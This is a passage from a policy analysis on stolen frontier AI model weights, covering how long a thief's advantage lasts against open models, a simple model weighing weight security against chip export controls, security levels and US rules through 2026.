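| 3 | 58% | 33% | 20 months | 4 years |
| 6 | 41% | 17% | 1 year | 2½ years |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 8 months | 19 months |
| 60 | 13% | 2% | 5 months | 13 months |

For a model that cost $200 million to train, about the reported cost of Gemini Ultra, the theft would save a thief $115 million after six months at the lowest factor and $26 million at the highest. An equal open model will nearly always appear before the small actor could train its own, so falling training costs hardly matter to it. The middle actor could train an equal model by about the time an open one appears, but only if the higher factors are right and it has a good research team.

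The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls for everyone. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months newer, cost $0.28. These are developers' prices, so the difference in compute is probably smaller. An earlier Epoch AI study found that models small enough to run on consumer chips match frontier models within a year.

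But the cheaper substitute is not always smaller. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s even at half a byte per parameter, while 16 would comfortably run a model like Mistral Large 4.

### A hypothetical theft in March 2026

Suppose someone copied the weights of Claude Mythos Preview on 27 March 2026. Nobody has reported such a theft. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was testing the model internally, according to *Claude Mythos*, a page on the model-tracking site LM Market Cap. If the thief took a month to get the model running, they could start serious work with it on 27 April.

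Selected partners got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On 23 April, four days before the thief was ready, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI noted that the two models performed similarly on a range of cyber benchmarks. From then on, the thief's main advantage over a paying customer was that nobody could supervise or cut off the stolen copy.

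Open models took longer. Those available in April were months behind, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the network in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company later published them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the closest comparison. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, too few to distinguish its result from the early Mythos version's three successes. If that counts as a match, the stolen weights stayed useful for three months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 22 for the early Mythos version. It also never achieved arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any program on the target) in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed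 models did so in 20 on average.

It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.3 caught up with the stolen model. In mid-October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3's cyber score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives mid-March to mid-April, a range that includes Mythos Preview's limited release. But Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. Counting back from that date gives February or earlier, in which case GLM-5.3 would not have caught up.

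The thief's lead in general ability ended by early November at the latest, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting Raschka's 93 days back from 3 December puts that model level with the closed frontier of about 1 September. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the open model was probably well ahead of the stolen one. The stolen weights were therefore useful for general work for about six months. For cyber attack, the evidence is consistent with anything from three months to more than seven.

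### Released and unreleased models

The March theft gave the thief more time than the theft of a model already on sale. If *a* is the model's age in months at the time of the theft, counted from its release, the thief has

*L* − *a* − *d*

useful months. For an unreleased model, *a* is negative, so the time until release is added to the lag. In the table, *d* is one month.

| When the thief copies the weights | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
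|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| On release day | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Three months after release | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Six months after release | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Developers hold models back for varying lengths of time. Anthropic confirmed Mythos on 27 March and released Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as the version for general use, 74 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic sold a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.7, which trailed Mythos in Anthropic's own comparison, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

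Many customers can already use a released model. Stealing it gives a thief secrecy, freedom from the developer's monitoring, and access if the developer refuses to serve them. These benefits are worth a lot to some thieves, but a thief who could open an account gains no extra ability from the theft. Stealing an unreleased model gives a thief abilities that nobody else outside the developer has, at least until a rival catches up.

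The division is less clear when a developer sells a restricted version. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to verified organisations. An assessor should therefore judge stolen weights by what they can do, which may be more than the public product does.

Stealing early also has a drawback, because the thief may get an unfinished model. A thief who waited a few weeks for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners would have got a much better model.

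### What keeps its value

A stolen model remains just as capable of causing harm after a better one is released. If it could take over a small, weakly defended network in April, it can still take over the same network in December, unless someone has improved the defences. This kind of use takes few chips, so even the small actor can keep at it for years.

Defences do improve, partly because of the lag, which AISI describes as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. LM Market Cap reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. But fixes take time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

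People disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Another expert in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. How fast a stolen model's harmful uses fade therefore depends on the target, as a browser maker can repair a flaw within weeks, while a hospital may run the same equipment for years.

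Once an open model has the same ability as the stolen one, the harm can continue, but the theft no longer adds much to it. An estimate of how much harm the theft added should therefore count only the months before an open model caught up. That lag doesn't matter when estimating how dangerous the thief is.

A thief's lead in AI research can also outlast the stolen model's advantage. Suppose the stolen model makes the thief's research 1.8 times as fast as unaided research, and the best open model would have made it 1.4 times as fast. (METR's findings at Anthropic imply about 1.8 for AI's effect there; the 1.4 is an assumption.) If the stolen model stays useful for five months, the thief gains the equivalent of two extra months of unaided research and keeps the results after open models catch up. The lead grows further only if those results speed up later research enough to outweigh the thief's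 shortage of chips for experiments.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers an extreme case where AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. The simulation is speculative, and according to the paper, guesswork significantly influences the results. If such systems existed, a few months of exclusive use could matter far more than the same months in 2026. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 copies. The large actor could hold that many long sessions on its free H100s, but they would almost certainly run much too slowly.

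A thief can also steal again. If it copies each new model on release day, once every *k* months, it has exclusive use of a frontier model for a share

(*L* − *d*) / *k*

of the time, up to 100%. With a lag of six months and one month of preparation, a theft every five months would give it exclusive use without a break, and one theft a year would give it 42% of the time. The victim may tighten its security after the first theft, as *AI 2027* assumes, but only if it discovers the theft. A thief who does get in again will probably need less time to prepare, because it already has serving software and the victim's next model is likely to resemble the last one.

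## Weighing weight security against chip controls

A government worried about stolen models can push developers to guard their weights better, restrict the chips a thief would run them on, or do both. But money, skilled staff and political support are limited, and the two policies work against different thieves.

### A simple model

Suppose an actor's total benefit from AI is

*C* × (*q* + *p* × *d*) + *p* × *H*

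Here *C* is the compute the actor can use, in H100-equivalents, and *q* is the quality of the best model it can run without stealing one, whether trained or downloaded. *p* is the chance of a successful theft, and *d* is the quality that the stolen model adds. *H* is the harm, such as breaking into a company's network, that the actor could do with the stolen model and very few chips. The first part of the formula grows with the number of chips, because each chip does more useful work with a better model. The second part doesn't grow, as long as the actor has enough chips to run the model.

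Let one unit of benefit be the work of one H100 running the actor's best lawful model, so that *q* is 1. Suppose that *d* is 0.5, so a stolen model makes each chip's work worth 50% more, that *p* is 40%, and that *H* is 1,000, so the low-compute harm matters as much as the work of 1,000 chips. These numbers are invented, and the pattern matters more than the totals.

| Policy | Small actor (100 chips) | Large actor (50,000 free) |
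|---|---|---|
| No change | 520 | 60,400 |
| Security halves *p* | 310 | 55,200 |
| Chip controls halve *C* | 460 | 30,400 |
| Both | 255 | 27,700 |

Halving *p* cuts the small actor's benefit by 40% but the large actor's by only 9%. Halving *C* cuts them by 12% and 50%, respectively.

Chip controls can't reduce *H*, the low-compute harm. If they cut the small actor from 100 chips to 16, about the fewest that comfortably run a model like Mistral Large 4, its benefit would still be 419, including 400 from *H*.

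Security is still worth more against an actor with more chips. Lowering *p* by one percentage point removes a hundredth of *C* × *d* + *H*, which is 10.5 units for the small actor and 260 for the large one. The large actor loses a smaller share of its total only because it gets so much from its own models.

Halving *p* does more than halving *C* if

*p* × *H* > *C* × *q*

The quality gain *d* drops out of the comparison because each policy halves the product *C* × *p* × *d*. With the numbers above, security does more than chip controls against any actor with fewer than 400 chips. It would do more against the large actor too only if *H* exceeded 125,000. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help a state build a biological weapon might well choose a number that high.

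The comparison also depends on the policy's goal. Of the 30,000 units that the large actor loses when *C* halves, 25,000 come from its own models and only 5,000 from the theft. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI in general will count all 30,000. If it only wants to limit what a theft is worth, halving *p* cuts slightly more, 5,200 units.

The experience of American and Chinese companies supports the assumption that chip controls hold back an actor's own models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, and that American companies can run far more experiments. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* quotes Liang as saying that his company needed four times the computing power for comparable results. But he attributed half of that gap to training efficiency and half to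 data efficiency. The fourfold gap is therefore a gap in methods, which stolen secrets could narrow, as well as a reason to want more chips.

### How chip controls change the incentive to steal

An actor with fewer chips for experiments will probably build worse models, which makes a stolen one more attractive. Suppose the controls halve the large actor's compute and lower *q* from 1 to 0.8. The victim's model stays at 1.5, so *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A successful theft was worth 26,000 units to the large actor before the controls (50,000 × 0.5 + 1,000), but is worth only 18,500 afterwards (25,000 × 0.7 + 1,000), because the actor has fewer chips to run the better model on. With compute halved, the value of theft would rise only if *d* more than doubled.

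The result is different if controls restrict training but not inference. Suppose the large actor loses the well-connected clusters it needs for training but keeps 50,000 chips that can run finished models. If *q* falls to 0.8, a successful theft is worth 36,000 units, 10,000 more than before. If the actor then puts more effort into stealing and *p* rises from 40% to 60%, its total benefit is 61,600, slightly more than before the controls.

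Stolen weights replacing scarce training compute is a realistic danger when a country makes enough chips for inference but imports its best training chips. China reportedly wants its companies to train models on H200s and run them on domestic processors. If American controls blocked the H200s and domestic production kept growing, stealing a finished model would become a better substitute for training one.

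Open-weight models limit the effect, since anyone can download one, so *q* can't fall below its quality. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so controls that slow those companies could keep *q* lower for everyone who relies on their models, including criminal groups far from China.

### What the model leaves out

The formula adds an actor's gains to the harm it does to others, as if a defender minded both equally. A government might not mind if better models improve care in a rival country's hospitals. The formula also assumes that doubling compute doubles its value, but a thief with a single target gains little from extra chips.

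Giving both actors the same *p* overstates the small actor's chances, because skilled thieves tend to have more resources. If the small actor's chance of success is 5%, halving it removes 26 units, while halving *C* removes 51, nearly all from what the actor does with its own models. Halving *p* removes less because a developer who already keeps amateurs out gains little from keeping them out more thoroughly, so the result doesn't show that chip controls are a good tool against criminals.

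The model also covers only one thief, but that thief can publish or resell the weights. If the weights become public, every small actor gets the chance to do *H*, and nobody can undo the release. Good security protects against all thieves, while chip controls apply only to the countries a government names.

The calculation also leaves out time. If open-weight models lag by six months and the thief needs a month of preparation, a model stolen on release day then stays ahead of them for five months. A *d* of 0.5 for five months averages about 0.2 over a year, which reduces the benefit of halving *p* for the large actor from 5,200 to about 2,300. Chip controls don't expire in the same way, although a thief who goes undetected can steal again.

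Finally, the table treats halving *p* and halving *C* as equally hard. Against the large actor, halving *C* removes nearly six times as much, so security is the better value only if halving *p* costs less than about a sixth of what halving *C* does. Nobody has published cost figures for either that would settle this.

### If the important models get stolen anyway

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (early 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expected that if very powerful AI arrived soon, American developers would have inadequate security and China would probably steal their models and algorithmic secrets. He thought the United States would likewise steal from a Chinese company that took the lead and kept its models closed.

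Greenblatt described three stages:

1. When AI can make research staff ten times as productive, security is perhaps SL3 at best, and anyone capable who wants the model can easily steal it. Some governments may not yet treat this as a top priority.
2. When AI outperforms the best human experts, security may have improved to SL4 at best, but governments are more aware of what is at stake and probably steal the model.
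3. When AI is far beyond human ability, he expects that security will be good enough to prevent theft, partly because earlier AI systems helped to build it. He also thinks that the effort to steal such a model could be unprecedented.

In his first two stages, *p* in the formula is close to 1, so the benefit is *C* × (*q* + *d*) + *H*, where *q* + *d* is the quality of the stolen model. The quality of the thief's own models, *q*, doesn't matter, because raising it lowers *d* by the same amount. This is why he thought DeepSeek's success was weak evidence about the gap between the two countries.

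The countries then differ in compute, in how long each takes to adapt a stolen model, and in how well each uses it. Greenblatt considered compute the most important because AI systems can speed up work on the other two. He concluded that chip controls matter a great deal but must cover the hardware used for inference as well as for large training runs.

His conclusion about controls follows if his forecast is right, but the forecast is untested. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic suggests that even his first stage hasn't arrived, and nobody has publicly shown that a state stole a frontier model. A commenter on his post also pointed out that compute wouldn't be all that mattered in a conflict, and asked who would win if one side had ten times the compute and the other five times the drones.

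Greenblatt still thought that small improvements in security were important and that strong security was essential before AI far surpassed people. But he expected strong Chinese competition to make security spending look less attractive and harder to sell politically. He also expected it to shorten the time Chinese companies need to adapt a stolen model.

The American rules of November 2026 partly cover inference. They limit rented capacity by total computing power, whatever the customer uses it for, and WilmerHale lists only one notable exception, for systems that recommend products or content. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence if its chips are used to train or supply models for companies in China or the other listed countries.

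However, the limit measures arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to inference capacity. A total of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or just over 5,000 H20s. With a model like Mistral Large 4, that many H20s could hold about 8,200 long agent sessions, more than twice as many as the middle actor's 5,000 H100s. A control meant to limit the use of stolen models would also have to count memory and memory bandwidth.

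### Do stolen weights undo chip controls?

Khanna's letters to the AI companies expressed the opposite worry to Greenblatt's, that a single theft could wipe out the American lead. If so, restricting chips would achieve little while the weights are easy to steal. In the model, a theft that raises the value of each chip by half makes up for losing a third of the chips, and one that doubles the value makes up for losing half. A theft therefore offsets some of the effect of the controls on large-scale uses, but a country with a tenth of its rival's chips will still be able to run far fewer copies of the AI.

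Khanna's worry is better founded for tasks that the actor's own model always fails. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardened network, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. It is not clear that any number of chips running the weaker model would have made up for that difference, so for such a task stolen weights could cancel the effect of years of chip controls.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. The formula supports part of their argument, because a developer loses some sales if a competitor steals its model, but other people suffer most of *H*. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

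### Do efficiency gains undo them?

Some analysts think chip controls are losing force whether or not anyone steals weights. Chatham House's April 2026 comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* gives three reasons. Demand for chips makes smuggling lucrative. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, designs and inference methods, so they depend less on raw computing power. Countries also compete on how quickly AI spreads through their economies, and small models can be enough for that.

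Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity encourages innovation. On this view, the controls pushed Chinese companies to find training methods that use chips very efficiently, and the companies will still have those methods when China can make its own advanced chips.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than both pieces suggest. RAND says the company had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls and said it trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, yet RAND says it matched the performance of the restricted H100. DeepSeek's early success is therefore better evidence of gaps in the first rules than of what a developer can do under strict ones.

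In January 2025, Amodei, who runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, reached the opposite conclusion from Chatham House. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made the controls more important. Just Security likewise argued that efficient Chinese developers could go much further with the resources of the leading American companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the controls could still play a critical role if the United States and its allies prevented large-scale smuggling and stopped Huawei and its manufacturing partner, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia.

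If new software doubles the number of tokens each chip produces, an actor with 50,000 chips gets twice as much from them, and it also loses twice as much for each chip it can't buy. Controls therefore still widen the gap between rivals. But the number of chips needed for any fixed task halves, so controls can't keep a particular ability out of a country's reach for long. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent harms that need little compute, but a smaller one if the aim is to limit how many copies of a model a rival can run.

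Chatham House recommends several layers of control rather than relying on chips alone. These are compute thresholds for training powerful models, limits on which queries people can run and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Query limits would not stop a thief who runs stolen weights on its own chips, though checks on cloud customers could catch one who rents computing power. None of these measures makes the weights harder to steal.

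### Could better security encourage a race?

Securing weights might also speed up a race between countries to build very powerful AI. If a country can easily steal its rival's best model, the winner won't keep its lead for long, so both countries have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing. If the weights are secure, the winner keeps its advantage, and both have a stronger reason to go faster.

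The model covers part of this argument, since a rival that can no longer steal loses *p* × *C* × *d* and may try to replace it by building a better model itself. But the effect could also go the other way, because a developer with a secure six-month lead can spend some of it on testing, while one that expects its model to leak within weeks has less time to spare. Companies also race for customers and investors, whatever happens to their weights. Nobody has measured how much any of this affects the pace of development, so the side effect is worth watching for but is a weak reason to leave weights unguarded.

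### What higher security would demand

The definitions of the highest security levels allow for some successful thefts, so *p* is above zero even at SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, reproduces that report's definitions. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state groups, which can run more than 100 of them a year. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

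The sequel mainly concerns algorithmic secrets, and each of its levels includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more. Up to SL2, the measures are ordinary good practice and put little burden on staff. At SL3 they begin to restrict daily work noticeably. At SL4 and SL5 they would probably change how a company operates:

- **Computers:** networks with no connection to the outside for sensitive work, frequent replacement of hardware, and independent checks on where the hardware came from.
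- **Buildings:** rooms shielded against escaping radio signals and sound, and biometric locks on the most sensitive areas.
- **Staff:** vetting to government standards, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications and social media, and remote work only from approved places.

Some of these measures might be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need SL4 or SL5 to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, even if they won't use them for years.

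Weights are easier to protect than secrets because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. The sequel suggests that a company could reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its secrets if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

That option is harder for a model on sale, because the developer has to run it on many chips, often in several data centres, to serve its customers. An unreleased model can stay in one place. Stealing it also gives a thief the longest period of exclusive use, so an unreleased model is the best candidate for SL4 protection when a developer can't protect everything.

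### Cost, delay and reversibility

Nobody appears to have published the cost of SL4 or SL5 in dollars. The largest cost may be slower research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If security measures made research 10% less productive at a company spending that much, they would waste about $400 million a year, not counting the cost of buildings and guards. The 10% figure is an assumption, and the loss could be much smaller if the measures covered only weights.

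Chip controls mainly hurt chipmakers and the countries that want to buy from them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, so a complete ban might cost it nearly $10 billion a year in sales. The loss to the United States would be smaller if other customers bought the chips instead. The controls also have diplomatic drawbacks. Chatham House argues that inconsistent American policy makes it hard for allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, to plan.

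Governments can impose chip controls quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The consequences of controls take longer to appear, because the chips a country already has keep working. An actor that could buy no more chips would lose half its share of the world's compute in about seven months if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year. But it could do as much harm with its own chips as before.

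Weight security takes longer to build. In a forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean estimated that moving it from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months with top-priority government support. Developers release new flagship models every few weeks or months, so the work has to start before anyone knows exactly which model it will protect.

A government can reverse a chip control with a new rule, as the Trump administration did with the H20 within months. A court could also change the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. WilmerHale also says the rule was controversial inside the government, and notes that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

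Failures of weight security are harder to reverse than lapses in chip controls. A government that relaxes chip controls for six months can't recall the chips sold in that time, but their number is limited and better chips gradually make them less important. A company whose security fails for a day may lose model weights that thieves can copy indefinitely. The stolen model's commercial value fades within months, but the thief can still use it against poorly defended targets years later. This difference favours spending on security early, even when chip controls look more effective.

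### The American rule that covered both

The United States briefly had a rule that covered both chips and weights. BIS announced this rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes three parts.

The part on chips extended licence requirements to many more countries. Each country had an allocation, and BIS would normally approve licences until the country used it up and refuse them afterwards. Close allies had an exception. Large American data centre companies could build abroad under a general authorisation if they kept at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the closest allies.

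The part on weights required a licence to send the most advanced closed models to much of the world. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), operations from later fine-tuning counted towards that total. BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models that took less compute to train than the most powerful open one. The control therefore lifted once open models caught up in training compute. This is a poor measure of whether they have caught up in capability, since an open developer with better methods could match a closed model using far fewer operations.

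The rule would also have set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

In the model, the chip allocations affected *C* and the storage conditions affected *p*. The licence requirement for weights did little to prevent theft directly, because thieves don't apply for licences, but it could have kept weights out of poorly protected foreign data centres. The rule had no equivalent for weights stored in the United States.

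Industry criticized the chip controls. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Jason Oxman, head of a technology trade group, as saying they could fragment global supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, said the controls would do nothing for American security.

The rule never took practical effect. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced its withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent advanced chips abroad, according to The National Law Review. When it came in November 2026, it formally removed most of the old rule, including, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule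 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the export classification created for weights.

### Policy on weights in December 2026

The United States therefore regulates chips in detail but has no standing export rule aimed at closed weights. It can still act against particular models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards. Such a letter limits who can lawfully use a model but doesn't make its weights harder to steal, and keeping a model off the market lengthens the time in which a thief would have a model that nobody else can use.

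Other measures are voluntary or still in Congress. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models, and ruled out using it to impose mandatory licences. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30- to 60-day review for dangerous abilities before release. A thief who copied a model at the start of a 60-day review would gain up to two extra months of exclusive use, so such a review strengthens the case for guarding unreleased weights.

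Another House bill, from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards to protect models from foreign exploitation. As MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes it, the part on protecting models is mainly about distillation.

Chip controls have more momentum than weight security. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push to tighten them through the year-end defence bill after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised to investigate Nvidia and the AI companies. On present plans, the United States is likely to add to its existing chip controls and leave most decisions about weight security to developers.

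### Guidance by type of threat

**Criminals and other small groups.** Weight security matters most against these groups, because they can do most of their harm with fewer than 100 chips. That is far below the 750 H100s at which the November rule applies, and no practical export control would detect so few. SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals. Much of the work needed for the levels below it is cheap, so developers should finish that work before attempting anything more ambitious. Helping likely victims repair their systems is also worthwhile, since it protects them from attacks that use open-weight models as well.

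Insiders and others who might publish the weights could put them in the hands of people with many more chips than the thief, so an assessor shouldn't estimate this threat from the thief's own chips. SL3 also covers disgruntled employees. A developer should limit the number of people who can access the full weights, particularly before release, when publication would give everyone a model that nobody outside the company had.

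A middle-sized state or company with 5,000 chips can run a stolen model on a useful scale but can't readily train a successor, so its best model is the one it steals or downloads. Weight security therefore removes much of its advantage, and defending against a capable state means aiming for SL4. Controls on rented chips also help if the rules cover the country where the actor is based, and a government can apply them within months.

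Chip controls do the most against a large rival state, provided they cover inference chips and rented capacity as well as training clusters. A government that restricts only training chips should expect more attempts at theft. Developers should most strongly protect unreleased models and, if the rival can train its own models, the methods for building the next one. Reaching security level 5 (SL5) would take a year or more, so a company that expects to have a model worth a top-priority theft operation in 2028 should start in 2027 at the latest.

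Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Chip controls limit only how many models the company can train this way. The original model's developer has to rely on checking its customers, limiting their use and hiding the model's full reasoning.
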